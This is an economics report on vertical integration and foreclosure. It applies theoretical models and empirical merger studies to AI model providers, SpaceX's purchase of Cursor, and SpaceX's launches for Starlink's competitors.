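Hold-up and foreclosure are hard to tell apart because both arise where competition is weak. In a market with many suppliers and buyers, no firm can hold up another or shut it out. Hart and Tirole therefore suggest that authorities concentrate on mergers where one of the firms is larger or more efficient than its competitors and the merging firms have done substantial business with outsiders. By that standard, a merger between a launch company and an AI developer deserves more scrutiny if the launch company carries satellites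 for the developer's competitors than if it mostly launches its own.

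## Economic models of access to AI

Before SpaceX bought it, Cursor depended on suppliers that were also its competitors. It built its code editor on models from several developers, including Anthropic, which sells its own coding tool, Claude Code. Anthropic earns money when Cursor uses its models but loses some when a programmer picks Cursor over Claude Code. Brookings' *What happens when AI companies compete with their customers?* (2026) warns that a supplier in this position may give rivals worse service than it gives itself. Economists have only recently begun to model when doing so would be profitable.

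### Selling access to a competitor

Besanson (2026), in *The Inference Bottleneck*, considers one provider that sells access to its AI model and also runs an app that competes with its customers' apps. The provider sets the price of access and the quality of service each app gets: how fast the model responds, how many requests it accepts, how much text it can take in and which features it offers. Rival developers then decide whether to enter the market, how much to invest in their apps and what to charge. Users tend to choose apps with higher quality and lower prices.

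The example values in this table are invented to show how the result works.

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| α | Share of an app's quality that depends on the provider's service | 0.8 |
| m | Provider's margin on each customer of its own app | 2 |
| S | Market share of the provider's app | 0.5 |
| s | Market share of each rival app | 0.1 |
| p | Access price, a flat fee from each active rival | 0.4 |
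| ρ | Probability that a rival enters | 0.8 |
| η | Percentage change in ρ when service quality changes by 1 per cent | 0.4 |
| q | Quality of the service that rivals get, from 0 to 1 | 0.32 |

The provider gives its own app better service than its rivals when

α × m × S × [(1 − S) + s] > p × ρ × η / q.

The left side is the gain from winning customers. The (1 − S) term covers customers who come because the provider's own app has improved, and the s term covers those who come because a rival's app has got worse. The right side is the access revenue the provider risks losing, because a rival with poor service is more likely to leave. In the example, the left side is 0.48 and the right side is 0.40. Besanson divides the difference by a cost parameter, set to 1 here, to get a service quality gap of 0.08 between the provider's own app (0.40) and its rivals' apps (0.32).

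If the margin on the provider's app rises by a quarter, to 2.5, each customer is worth more and the gap widens to 0.19. If the access price rises by a quarter instead, the provider loses a larger fee whenever a rival leaves, so it treats rivals better and the gap narrows to 0.04. Raising η by a quarter has the same effect. Besanson's η covers rivals that close, move to another provider or send some of their requests elsewhere, so a higher value represents easier switching, among other things.

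These comparisons hold market shares fixed, although altering service would change them. The provider also chooses the access price, but Besanson does not solve for it. The result on price is therefore best read as a comparison between two providers whose prices differ for reasons outside the model.

A gap can arise even when the provider makes its rivals' service only slightly worse, because it can also improve service for its own app. With the same numbers, a supplier with no app of its own would offer a quality of about 0.36. Rivals of the integrated provider get 0.32, so roughly half of the 0.08 gap is worse service for them and the rest is better service for the provider's own app. When the margin rises to 2.5, rivals' service falls only to 0.31, and nearly all of the widening comes from the provider's investment in its own app.

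The flat access fee probably makes poor service look more profitable than it is. Besanson and Celani (2026) note in a companion paper that providers commonly charge by the token. A provider that charges this way loses revenue as soon as customers use a rival's app less, even if the rival stays with the provider.

#### Lock-in, restricted models and detection

In a two-period extension, the provider treats rivals well until they have built their products around its model. It then lowers their service until they are indifferent between staying and paying to switch. Developers who foresee this may never enter the market.

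Besanson also considers a provider that keeps its strongest model for selected customers. Anthropic did this in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, which it offered only to about 12 partners because the model can find security flaws. The provider's private gain from the restriction grows with the difference between the strongest model and the one other customers get, and with the share of customers excluded. Society may still benefit from the restriction if the stronger model is dangerous. Besanson points out that Anthropic's partners included two of its competitors, Google and Microsoft.

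Outsiders would find it hard to detect whether a provider was giving some customers worse service. Besanson and Celani explain that customers cannot see whose requests are served first, and that the provider can attribute differences in service to limited capacity, safety or the prevention of abuse. When developers complained in early 2026 that Anthropic's Opus 4.6 had deteriorated, some suspected that the company had moved computing power to newer models. Anthropic denied it. Besanson treats the suspicion as a hypothesis to test, since a capacity shortage or a change in workloads could lead to the same complaints.

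A test of how a provider treats rivals would compare responses to identical requests sent through its own app and its paid interface, at the same time of day and over several months. The comparison would be imperfect because the app may add search, stored answers or hidden instructions for reasons unrelated to rivals.

#### The figures for actual companies

Besanson illustrates the theory with service gaps of 0.27 for Google, 0.20 for OpenAI and 0.02 for Anthropic's consumer business. He calculated these figures rather than measuring them. He assigned several of the inputs by judgement, including α, η and the cost parameter, and describes the results as a "comparative risk mapping".

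The figure for Google also doesn't follow from the formula. Besanson writes that readers can reconstruct the gaps by substituting the published values, but with his values for Google and its 20 rivals, the formula gives a gap of at most about 0.05, whatever the market shares. If rivals' service is set at the level that maximises the provider's profit, as the theory requires, the gap becomes negative, meaning rivals get better service than Google's own app. His estimate that discrimination costs users $35 billion to $95 billion a year assumes the published gaps are correct, so it is no more reliable than they are.

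Besanson also assumes a single supplier, which further limits the analysis, though he cites estimates that Anthropic had 32 per cent of business use of models through paid interfaces, OpenAI 25 per cent and Google 20 per cent. He defends the assumption by arguing that many customers are tied to one supplier in practice, but accepts that software for switching between models weakens the incentive to discriminate.

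### When the developer owns the application

SpaceX's purchase of Cursor gave the code editor a supplier with the same owner. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025; revised November 2026) examines whether users gain from such a merger.

The analysis has two periods. In the first, one developer licenses its model to a company that adapts it for users. In the second, a newcomer offers a competing model for a low fee. The first developer chooses how much documentation, software and other material to publish. This openness makes its model cheaper to adapt, but also helps the company adapt the newcomer's model. The company's experience with the first model encourages it to stay by lowering the cost of doing so.

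The licence fee discourages the company from investing in adaptation. Suppose each unit of use brings the company $5, of which it pays $2.50 to the developer. The company then invests as though each unit were worth only $2.50. After a merger there is no fee, so the firm keeps the full $5 and, at the same level of openness, invests twice as much. The gain resembles that from eliminating double marginalisation, except that it comes through a better product instead of a lower price.

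In the main version of the analysis, the merged firm must also use its own model in both periods. Xu and colleagues assume that the two models are equally capable, so the only advantage of the rival model that the merger blocks is that it is cheaper to adapt. The harm from losing it depends on how much the company learns from using the first model. The table applies their formulas to one of their numerical examples, with adaptation and user benefit in the economic model's units.

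| Strength of learning | Ownership | Adaptation, period 1 | Adaptation, period 2 | Total benefit to users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Separate | 3.1 | 14.1 | 104 |
| 0 | Merged | 6.3 | 6.3 | 39 |
| 0.1 | Separate | 3.1 | 14.1 | 104 |
| 0.1 | Merged | 6.3 | 10.2 | 71 |
| 0.2 | Separate | 1.7 | 7.5 | 30 |
| 0.2 | Merged | 6.3 | 14.1 | 118 |

The merger starts to benefit users when the strength of learning passes about 0.17. With no learning, a company separate from the developer would switch to the newcomer in the second period. The merger prevents that, and users lose more than they gained from the extra investment in the first period. When the strength of learning is 0.2, a separate developer finds it worthwhile to keep its customer by publishing less. A merged firm has no customer to lose, so it publishes everything, and users are about four times better off than without the merger.

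These numbers depend heavily on the newcomer's low fee, which Xu and colleagues assume. They also include only one application company, so the merged firm has no rival apps to deny its AI model. The harm here is to the newcomer, which loses its route to users, while in Besanson's theory the harm is to competing apps. One merger could cause both harms, since SpaceX could stop Cursor from using Anthropic's models and also give other code editors worse access to Grok.

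A merger does less damage if the application can still use other AI models. In an extension of the analysis, the merged firm can use the newcomer's model for some of its work, and does so when this is more profitable. But it ignores the losses to users and the newcomer, so it may drop the newcomer's model even when keeping it would be better for society. Which models Cursor offers under SpaceX therefore matters more than the change of owner.

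Xu and colleagues also find that requiring full openness can backfire. A developer that charges a low fee to build up its customer's experience may stop trying to keep the customer once everything it publishes helps a rival. It then raises its fee while it still can, and adaptation may fall. A subsidy for using models can similarly fail if the developer raises its fee by more than the subsidy.

### Fees, competition and concentration

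*Artificial Intelligence, Competition, and Welfare* (Athey and Scott Morton, 2025) models a foreign monopolist that sells AI to companies throughout an economy. It charges each company an access fee and a fee for each unit of use. The usage fee raises the companies' costs, and the access fee reduces the number that can survive. If a regulator caps one fee, the monopolist raises the other. The monopolist doesn't own any of the companies that buy its AI, so the model covers high prices but not discrimination in favour of the monopolist's own businesses. Athey and Scott Morton leave to later research which layers are likely to become bottlenecks.

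More competition among applications doesn't always help users. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (Qian, Mehra and Liu, 2025) analyses a provider and two competing companies that adapt its model with their own data. Stronger price competition lowers what users pay, but it also lowers the return on adaptation, so the products may get worse. Qian and colleagues find that policies to strengthen price competition benefit users only when computing or data preparation is expensive, while computing subsidies benefit them only when those costs are low. Policies that strengthen competition on quality always benefit users in their analysis.

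Competition among developers could make Besanson's problem worse. *Up the Stack*, an essay on the business of AI, argues that competition will push the price of using a model towards the cost of running it. Developers would then look for profit in vertical integration and in products that customers find hard to leave. In Besanson's formula, a low access price, a high margin on applications and high switching costs all widen the gap. However, a price close to cost usually means that a badly treated customer has other developers to choose from.

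Korinek and Vipra (2024) warn in *Concentrating Intelligence* that competition could suffer if the market tips towards one or a few developers, or if developers integrate vertically. According to *AI monopolies*, Economic Policy's summary of their work, they expect developers to have growing reasons to integrate with suppliers of chips and data and with makers of consumer products.

So far, the market for AI models looks less concentrated than the market for the hardware they run on. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of supply-chain chokepoints, puts the concentration index for developers of leading models at around 490 in 2025, far below the American threshold of 1,800. When developers are grouped by country, the index was about 5,539 in 2026, because nearly all of them are American or Chinese. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) counts business relationships between companies and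 gets the equivalent of 360 for models and 540 for computing and hardware. That method gives a small contract the same weight as a large one, and an index based on revenue would probably be higher. The OECD also found that leadership in models had changed hands repeatedly while computing, data and skills remained concentrated. On this evidence, the assumption of a single supplier suits some kinds of hardware better than models.

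### Computing capacity and energy as the withheld input

Economists have paid less attention to firms that withhold computing capacity or electricity from competing AI developers. Qian and colleagues treat computing as a cost to the provider, and in their analysis every customer can buy as much as it will pay for. In *Test-Time Compute Games* (2026), several providers compete by choosing how much computing to use on each request, but none controls another's supply.

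An appendix to *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) comes closer, although the shortage it describes is not deliberate. If each provider has limited capacity, the cost of taking on another client may rise so steeply that clients cannot switch providers. In Besanson's terms, a shortage lowers η, so a provider could worsen its service with less risk of losing customers.

Research on energy has mostly examined how data centres affect the power market. *Market Efficiency and Capacity Investment under Flexible Price-Making Loads* (2026) simulates an artificial regional grid with data centres that are large enough to affect electricity prices and can shift their work to cheaper hours or places. Acting in their own interest, the data centres achieve 75 per cent of the savings that a central planner could get by moving work between hours, and 93 per cent of the savings from moving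 it between places. They deliberately forgo most of the rest because shifting more work would raise the low prices they benefit from. This market power over electricity would harm a competing AI developer only if the two bought power in the same market.

*Power Couple?* (2026) models the link between AI development and investment in renewable energy, including a version with two competing developers. Competition makes their plans more sensitive to the supply of renewable power, but neither developer owns that supply or can deny it to the other.

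No formal model appears to cover launch, energy, networks and AI models together. Combining several two-layer models would not be enough, because the profits and losses from refusing to supply a rival add up across layers. Suppose a company earns $4 a month from launches for each customer of a rival's orbital AI service, and 40 per cent of those customers would switch to its own service if it refused to launch for the rival. If the company earns $8 a month from each new AI customer, the refusal gains it $3.20 for each of the rival's customers but costs it $4, so it loses money. If each new customer also brings in $3 from its satellite network, the gain rises to $4.40 and the refusal is profitable. But if the rival had also been renting that network, earning the company $1 for each of the rival's customers, the refusal would cost $5 and again lose money.

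A useful model would therefore need to track what rivals buy at every layer and what they would do if one layer were closed to them. It would need at least two suppliers in some layers, limits on capacity, and realistic delays, since a developer can change its model supplier much faster than it can build a power plant or a rocket. Orbital data centres would have to compete with those on the ground, or the model would exaggerate the importance of launch. It would also have to account for regulated prices in electricity and networks, owners who hold different shares of each business, and the savings that integration can bring. Most of the data it requires, such as margins on internal sales and prices in long-term contracts, are in the companies' private accounts.

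## Statistical studies of past vertical integration

Records of older industries are better than those of AI. Economists have used supermarket scanner data, petrol price surveys and lists of cable channels, which go back decades, to measure what changed after suppliers merged with their customers.

Comparing integrated firms with independent ones can mislead, because firms choose whether to integrate. An oil company might buy petrol stations in cities where petrol is already expensive, and the high prices there would then look like a result of the purchase. The better studies use a merger that changed ownership in some places, or for some products, but not in others, and compare how prices changed in the two groups. Economists call this a difference-in-differences comparison.

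### Cheaper own products, dearer rival products

In the United States, Coca-Cola, PepsiCo and Dr Pepper Snapple make soft-drink concentrate. Bottlers add carbonated water and set the price that shops pay. Many bottle Dr Pepper alongside Coca-Cola or Pepsi. In 2009 and 2010, Coca-Cola and PepsiCo bought the bottlers that accounted for about three-quarters of their sales of bottled and canned drinks, but other bottlers stayed independent.

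Luco and Marshall (2020), in *The Competitive Impact of Vertical Integration by Multiproduct Firms*, used this patchwork to study prices in 443 counties between 2007 and 2012, using about 49 million weekly shop records. Where an integrated bottler sold Dr Pepper, the average price of a two-litre bottle rose by about 7 cents after the mergers. Elsewhere it rose by about 2 cents, a difference of 5 cents. The same calculation for Pepsi gives a fall of 3 cents. These raw figures overstate the effect on Dr Pepper because they ignore differences between shops and between counties. Once those differences are taken into account, Dr Pepper Snapple's drinks became 1.2 to 1.5 per cent more expensive.

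Suppose a bottler earns 20 cents on each bottle of cola and the same on each bottle of Dr Pepper. When it merges with the cola company, it also keeps the 15 cents that the cola company used to earn on the concentrate. The end of double marginalisation gives it a reason to cut the price of cola. But it now gains 15 cents whenever a customer switches from Dr Pepper to cola, so it has a reason to raise the price of Dr Pepper. Shops cannot avoid the increase by switching bottlers, because only one bottler may sell Dr Pepper in each territory.

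| Drinks bottled by an integrated firm | Change in price, average product | Change in price, weighted by sales | Change in revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coca-Cola | −0.9% (uncertain) | −0.6% (uncertain) | +1.7% |
| PepsiCo | −0.8% (uncertain) | −2.2% | +2.2% |
| Dr Pepper Snapple | +1.2% | +4.8% | −1.3% |

Estimates marked "uncertain" could be due to chance. Luco and Marshall also compared drinks within the same shop, some from integrated bottlers and some from independent ones. In this comparison, prices of the integrated firms' own brands fell by 1.2 per cent, which is unlikely to be due to chance, and prices of Dr Pepper Snapple's brands rose by 1.5 per cent. The two methods rest on different assumptions, so their agreement makes the findings somewhat more credible.

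The timing of the price changes is less favourable to the mergers. Dr Pepper's price rose immediately and stayed up. The price of the integrated firms' own brands fell only after about seven quarters, so something other than the mergers may have caused the fall. Across all soft drinks, weighted by sales, prices did not measurably change. An authority that checked only the average price would have missed that Dr Pepper drinkers paid more and the company behind the brand lost revenue.

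### When the owner withholds the product

Some American cable companies that owned regional sports channels, which show local teams' games, refused to sell them to satellite television companies at any price. Federal access rules prohibited discrimination by channels that distributors owned, but covered only channels delivered to distributors by satellite. Comcast in Philadelphia and Cox in San Diego sent their sports channels over land and withheld them from both national satellite companies.

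Crawford, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *The Welfare Effects of Vertical Integration in Multichannel Television Markets*, used these two exceptions to estimate how strongly an integrated firm acts on its incentive to harm rivals. Their data run from 2000 to 2010 and cover 39.7 million households in an average year. They estimated how much viewers valued each channel from what people watched and which service they bought. They then simulated 26 sports channels under three arrangements: with no cable or satellite company as owner, with such an owner bound by the access rules, and with such an owner free to withhold the channel from rivals.

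With the rules in force, integration cut the average cable bill by 1.2 per cent, or 67 cents a month, and cable systems carried the sports channel more widely. Without the rules, the owner withheld the channel from rivals in 4 of the 26 cases. In the other 22, it charged rivals about 18 per cent more than it would have under the rules. Consumers still gained an average of 39 cents per household per month compared with no integration. In the four markets where the owner withheld the channel, Crawford and colleagues could not distinguish the gain from zero.

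The cable companies that withheld a channel they owned from satellite television reached more than about 85 per cent of homes in the channel's region. This is consistent with their incentives, because withholding a channel loses the owner satellite fees across the whole region but gains it customers only where it has a network. If the owner reaches half the region, a fan in the other half who gives up satellite television to watch the local team will subscribe to another cable company.

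The average gain is sensitive to the weight an integrated firm gives to the profits it makes when a rival loses the channel. Crawford and colleagues set this weight at 1.4, the lowest value that could explain what happened in both Philadelphia and San Diego. At a weight of 3, the average effect on consumers changes from a gain of 1.3 per cent to a loss of 0.2 per cent. The simulations also leave out investment. In them, integration without the access rules lowered satellite companies' profits by 3.2 per cent, and a less profitable satellite company may compete less hard in later years.

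These are predictions from an economic model, but a real merger in the same industry also raised rivals' costs. In 2004 the satellite company DirecTV came under common ownership with News Corp, which owned the Fox channels. *Evaluating the Evidence on Vertical Mergers* (Beck and Scott Morton, 2020) reports that the Federal Communications Commission later found that fees for News Corp's channels had risen faster than fees for other national channels. The Commission did not measure whether DirecTV's own customers gained.

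Petrol refiners face a similar choice, because they sell to independent stations that compete with their own. Hastings and Gilbert (2005), in *Market Power, Vertical Integration and the Wholesale Price of Gasoline*, studied mergers on the American West Coast that increased integration by different amounts in different markets. After allowing for costs and the number of competing refiners, they found that independents paid higher wholesale prices where integration had increased, as the theory of raising rivals' costs predicts. In an earlier version covering 26 metropolitan areas, *Vertical Integration in Gasoline Supply*, Gilbert and Hastings noted that theory alone could not predict whether integration would raise or lower prices, because it creates pressures both ways.

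Estimates of how one merger affected retail petrol prices differed widely depending on the data used. ARCO, an integrated refiner, bought the independent chain Thrifty in southern California. Justine Hastings estimated in 2004 that the purchase had raised prices at nearby competing stations by 5 cents a gallon. Christopher Taylor, Nicholas Kreisle and Paul Zimmerman repeated the comparison in 2010 with another company's price records and estimated an increase of 0.4 cents. Neither sample matched the true mix of stations, though Hastings's came closer. She also found that prices did not depend on whether ARCO ran a former Thrifty station itself or left it to a dealer. If so, the price increase probably came mainly from the loss of an independent chain, a horizontal effect, rather than from vertical ownership.

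### Lower prices in cement and electricity

Cement makers sell to plants that mix concrete, and wet concrete cannot travel far, so each city is more or less its own market. In *Cementing Relationships*, Ali Hortaçsu and Chad Syverson (2007) compared American cities over 34 years as the share of concrete sold by integrated firms changed. More integration was associated with lower prices and more concrete sold, the opposite of what foreclosure would produce.

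The study traced the productivity gain to the size of a firm's local concrete operations. A firm with several concrete plants in one city can send each order from whichever plant has a truck free, and firms with equally large local operations but no cement business were about as productive as the integrated firms. The study is good evidence against widespread foreclosure in that industry. It is much weaker evidence that buying a supplier lowers costs, because buying a cement works without adding concrete plants would not have brought the savings.

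The case for vertical links is stronger in electricity. *Vertical Arrangements, Market Structure, and Competition*, by James Bushnell, Erin Mansur and Celeste Saravia (2008), studies the wholesale electricity markets of California, New England and the mid-Atlantic (PJM) in the summer of 1999. In New England and PJM, many power producers also had to supply households and businesses at prices set in advance, either through their own retail companies or under long contracts. California's utilities had sold many of their plants and had few such contracts.

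Suppose a producer generates 1,000 megawatt-hours and can raise the wholesale price by $10 per megawatt-hour if it holds back some output, losing $2,000 in profit on the output it withholds. If it has no retail customers, it gains about $10,000 from the higher price, so it holds back. If it has already promised customers 900 megawatt-hours at a fixed price, it gains only about $1,000, so it does better to run its plants. Bushnell and his co-authors simulated competition with and without these commitments. In their simulations, if regulators had blocked the commitments in New England and PJM, prices would have been vastly higher, and inefficient production would have wasted an amount equal to more than 45 per cent of what production cost with the commitments in place.

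Long contracts restrain a producer here just as effectively as owning a retailer does, because the restraint comes from the promise to sell at a fixed price. The result concerns the price of power and does not show whether a producer that owns a retailer would treat a competing retailer fairly.

### Supply links across industries

Boehm and Sonntag (2021), in *Vertical Integration and Foreclosure*, followed supply relationships among large companies in many industries and countries, which avoids relying on a single industry that may not be typical. A supply relationship was more likely to end if the supplier merged with one of the buyer's competitors than if it merged with an unrelated firm. This was true of both domestic and foreign mergers, and the effect was stronger where there were few other suppliers.

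A supplier might have looked for a merger partner because its relationship with a customer was already failing. To test this, Boehm and Sonntag looked at mergers that were announced or rumoured in the press but never completed. These did not break relationships. They also looked at mergers that followed a fall in the supplier's share price caused by outflows from mutual funds, which have little to do with the supplier's customers, and got their original result again.

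Buyers' sales dropped substantially when a supplier joined a competitor, but dropped less if the buyers already had other suppliers. Some buyers may have ended the relationship themselves to avoid depending on a competitor. Beck and Scott Morton note that the data don't include prices or quality, so they cannot show whether final consumers were worse off.

The efficiencies also look less universal in broad data. Atalay, Hortaçsu and Syverson found in 2014 that almost half of the upstream plants in vertically integrated American firms reported no shipments to their own company. A merger cannot remove a markup on goods that the two parts of the firm never trade. The three economists suggested that such firms share management and know-how instead, though company size explained most of the differences they found between integrated plants and others.

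### Why the surveys disagree

Lafontaine and Slade's *Vertical Integration and Firm Boundaries* (2007) reviewed about 25 years of studies on which activities firms bring in-house and how this affects prices, output, investment and profits. It concluded that integration usually benefited consumers as well as firms, and that competition authorities should have to show harm before challenging it. Lawyers and economists have cited the survey ever since to support lenient enforcement.

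Beck and Scott Morton reviewed the 31 studies of the effects of integration in that survey and a similar one from 2005, and sorted them by method.

| Method | Studies | Limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Description without statistics | 2 | No measure of gains or losses |
| Share prices and related measures | 6 | A rival's shares fall whether the merged firm cuts its costs or shuts the rival out |
| Markets where the law restricted integration | 4 | The laws protected local retailers, so the results may not apply where firms merge to gain market power |
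| Different firms at one time | 8 | Integrated firms may differ from others in ways nobody measured |
| The same firms or markets over time | 11 | Seven have no clear implication for consumers |

Of the four remaining studies, three found benefits, in soft drinks, health care and power stations, while Hastings and Gilbert's study of petrol found harm. Two of the three favourable studies did not test for foreclosure.

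The two readings differ mainly in what they count as evidence. Lafontaine and Slade reasoned roughly that if thirty imperfect studies mostly find savings and few find harm, it is reasonable to suspect that savings are common. Beck and Scott Morton ask whether each study could have found harm if there had been any. A study of a power station's fuel costs could not have detected foreclosure, so its failure to find any does not count in a merger's favour.

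They also point out that economists can study only the mergers that took place. Suppose companies propose ten mergers, seven that would lower prices and three that would raise them, and the authorities block those three. A later study would find that every completed merger lowered prices, but this would not show that the authorities could safely stop checking. Conditions on mergers cause the same difficulty. When Time Warner bought Turner's cable channels in 1996, the settlement required it to carry a rival news channel, so later data on how it treated rivals partly reflect the settlement.

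Beck and Scott Morton then reviewed 17 newer studies. Eleven contained some evidence of harm, and nine contained some evidence of benefit. Four contained both, and one contained neither. The Global Antitrust Institute, a research centre at George Mason University, had concluded from twelve of the same studies that vertical relationships are generally harmless or good for competition.

The count of eleven is generous because it includes Taylor's estimate of 0.4 cents a gallon and two studies of mergers between hospitals or between doctors of different specialties, which sell complementary services but do not supply each other. Without those three, the newer evidence is about even, which still does not support a favourable presumption. In the published article, Beck and Scott Morton (2021) call the evidence "decidedly mixed".

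Lafontaine and Slade have since largely come to share this view. Slade (2020), in *Vertical Mergers*, warned that many of the industries in these studies are fairly competitive and that researchers often test for benefits or for harm but not both. She also saw problems in adapting the screening tools for horizontal mergers to vertical ones. Lafontaine and Slade (2021), in *Presumptions in Vertical Mergers*, concluded that the evidence did not yet support a presumption for or against strictly vertical mergers. The remaining dispute is over who should bear the burden of proof while the evidence is so limited, and more statistical studies of the same kind won't settle it.

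### How far the results apply to AI

The conditions under which harm appeared in these studies are more useful than the percentages, since there is no reason to expect AI prices to move by the same amounts. Boehm and Sonntag found that relationships between suppliers and buyers broke most often where buyers had few other suppliers. Crawford and colleagues found that owners refused to supply rivals where they could win most of the customers those rivals would lose. Both conditions also follow from theory, and neither depends on what the firms sell.

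Since SpaceX bought Cursor, the editor has sold its owner's model, Grok, alongside Anthropic's models, much as a bottler owned by a cola company sells its owner's cola alongside Dr Pepper. If Cursor pays a markup on Anthropic's models and none on Grok, it gains when a programmer switches to Grok, and it could encourage switching by charging more for Anthropic's models. But a programmer who dislikes the new price can go to Anthropic directly, whereas a shop could get Dr Pepper only from the one bottler in its territory. The effect on prices should therefore be weaker than it was for soft drinks, unless programmers find the editor hard to leave. Researchers could track the price and usage limits of each model inside Cursor to make the same kind of comparison that Luco and Marshall made within shops.

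Their comparison between counties would be harder to repeat for AI mergers. AI companies usually offer the same service across a whole country at the same time, so a merger leaves no unaffected region for comparison. By the spring of 2028, seven quarters after SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor, both companies will probably have replaced their models several times, and prices will have changed for many reasons besides the merger.

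The studies also contain little about whether integration helps firms change faster, which may be its greatest advantage in AI. Chris Forman and Anne Gron found in 2011 that insurers with exclusive agents adopted internet services for customers sooner than insurers whose agents also served competitors. The insurers with exclusive agents had contracts with them but did not own them, so the finding supports close coordination more than it supports mergers.

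Shortages of computing capacity probably shift the balance towards harm. Bottlers that cut their prices could fill more bottles, but a company whose data centres are full has no more capacity to sell and little reason to charge less. It still has an incentive to move scarce capacity from a competitor to its own products.

Electricity is the closest precedent for a shortage of AI computing capacity, since power stations also reach their limits at busy times. Vertical integration was beneficial there because producers could not escape their retail commitments. AI subscriptions also have a fixed monthly price, but a company short of capacity can often lower its usage limits, so the price alone doesn't constrain it in the same way.

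The largest gap in these studies is in measuring quality. Dr Pepper is the same drink whoever bottles it, so its price captures most of what a merger changes for the customer. Price captures less for video games, which vary in quality. Ricard Gil and Frederic Warzynski (2015) found that among American video games sold between 2000 and 2007, those from integrated companies sold more copies at higher prices. They attributed slightly more of this advantage to spacing out releases, which softens competition, than to better games. But they had no direct measure of quality, and counted as quality whatever their other explanations left over.

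A study of AI mergers based on prices would not detect the harm if an integrated company slowed a competitor's service but kept the price the same. It would also miss the benefit if a merger improved the product without raising the price. Researchers would need to start testing the service before the merger to measure either effect, because they cannot test a model after its developer has withdrawn it.

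## Rocket launch, satellites and data centres in orbit

SpaceX has sold launches to Starlink's competitors since 2022. Its treatment of them is the best available guide to how it would treat AI developers that wanted to put their own computers in orbit. Launches are also easier to observe than the quality of an AI service, because every flight is public and nearly every satellite has a known owner.

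### SpaceX's share of launches and satellites

In 2025 SpaceX flew 11 of the 12 American national security missions that needed a medium or heavy rocket, and all five of NASA's crew and cargo flights to the International Space Station. It carried out 85 per cent of all American launches that year, according to Politico, quoted in Political Wire's *Space Force Scrambles as SpaceX Retires Its Major Rocket* (2026).

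Starlink has kept growing since the prospectus. It had 13.6 million subscribers at the end of September 2026, up from 10.3 million in March, and 11,100 satellites, up from about 9,600, according to Telecompaper's *SpaceX Q3 revenues nearly triple on AI business expansion, Starlink growth*. Amazon's competing network, Leo, had 432 satellites in early December, 許 (2026) reported in *貝佐斯左右手互捧 力拼低軌軍備賽！亞馬遜下訂120次發射 藍色起源奪史上最大火箭合約*.

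Starlink's growth gives a rough idea of how much of SpaceX's 80 per cent share of mass to orbit is captive. The network added 900 satellites in the third quarter of 2026, 26 of them launched on Starship, SpaceX's new rocket. The company's current rocket, the Falcon 9, usually carries between 24 and 29, so the other 874 needed 30 to 36 flights. The Falcon 9 flew 165 times in 2025, according to TechSpot's *SpaceX has stopped taking Falcon 9 bookings past 2028*, or about 41 times a quarter. If it kept up that pace in 2026, at least 70 per cent of its flights in the third quarter carried Starlink satellites.

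The table shows how this affects SpaceX's market share, per 100 tonnes launched worldwide. It assumes that Starlink makes up three-quarters of the mass SpaceX launches. The last row also assumes that Chinese and Russian rockets carry half of the mass that SpaceX doesn't launch. Export controls and sanctions prevent most Western customers from using those rockets.

| What counts as the market | SpaceX | Other rockets | SpaceX's share |
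|---|---|---|---|
| All launches | 80 tonnes | 20 tonnes | 80% |
| All launches except Starlink | 20 tonnes | 20 tonnes | 50% |
| Launches open to Western customers, except Starlink | 20 tonnes | 10 tonnes | 67% |

Even a 50 per cent share adds 2,500 points to the concentration index, above the American threshold of 1,800 for a highly concentrated market. The flights that carry SpaceX's own satellites also matter to outside customers, because SpaceX could sell some of them if it chose to launch fewer satellites.

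### Launches sold to competitors

In March 2022, after the invasion of Ukraine, Russia's space agency refused to launch satellites for OneWeb, a satellite internet company based in London. OneWeb signed a contract with SpaceX within three weeks, and the first launch followed that December. The companies kept the terms confidential, so outsiders cannot tell whether OneWeb paid more than other customers. Eutelsat, the French operator that now owns OneWeb, still uses SpaceX. SatNews' *Amazon Leo Scheduled to Launch 40 Satellites on ULA Vulcan Rocket* (2026) reported that Eutelsat was preparing 32 replacement satellites for a SpaceX launch on 30 November 2026.

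SpaceX had little to gain by refusing to launch OneWeb's satellites. OneWeb sells to telecoms companies, airlines and governments, while most of Starlink's customers in 2022 were households, so Starlink would have won few customers from OneWeb. OneWeb could also use an Indian rocket, which launched two batches of its satellites.

Amazon is a harder test, because it competes with Starlink for households. In 2022 it bought 68 launches from three other companies and none from SpaceX. A shareholder sued, and in 2023 Amazon ordered three launches on SpaceX's Falcon 9. They flew in July, August and October 2025 with 24 satellites each, according to *amazon buys 10 more falcon 9 launches to accelerate leo broadband constellation*. Amazon ordered ten more in late 2025. None of those ten had flown by 4 December 2026, which *Amazon Secures 120 Launches from Blue Origin for Leo Network* (Jack C., 2026)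 attributed to SpaceX's backlog of orders.

A wait of about a year for a launch is not suspicious in itself. Amazon's first three Falcon 9 launches took at least 18 months from order to flight, though Amazon had few satellites ready then. In January 2026 Amazon asked the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) for more time because of a launch shortage. The causes it gave, as reported in Gizmodo's *Feds to Amazon*, were manufacturing problems, the grounding of new rockets and crowded spaceports, and none of these involves SpaceX refusing to launch its satellites.

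But SpaceX launches mostly for itself, so its backlog is partly a choice. At its 2025 pace, the Falcon 9 flies ten times in about three weeks. SpaceX could have flown all of Amazon's launches by postponing about a month's worth of Starlink flights. If customers that ordered at the same time and don't compete with Starlink had their satellites launched sooner, Amazon's delay would look like foreclosure.

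Vertical arithmetic can roughly estimate what SpaceX could gain by refusing outright to launch Amazon's satellites. Starlink has about 1,225 subscribers per satellite and, based on Telecompaper's figures, earned about $257 per subscriber in the third quarter before interest, tax, depreciation and some other costs, or roughly $1,030 a year. If Amazon's satellites eventually served as many customers each, one Falcon 9 load of 24 would serve about 29,000 customers, who would be worth $30 million a year to Starlink. Suppose a fifth of them would otherwise choose Starlink, a satellite lasts five years and SpaceX makes $30 million on a launch. SpaceX would then gain 0.2 × $30 million × 5 = $30 million by refusing and lose the same amount in launch profit, so it would break even.

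This probably overstates the gain. The earnings figure leaves out the cost of building satellites and includes contracts with governments and large companies, and Amazon could launch some of its satellites on other rockets. Delaying Amazon's launches would cost SpaceX less than refusing them. When its rockets are full, SpaceX can give Amazon's place in the queue to Starlink, keep Amazon's order and lose almost nothing.

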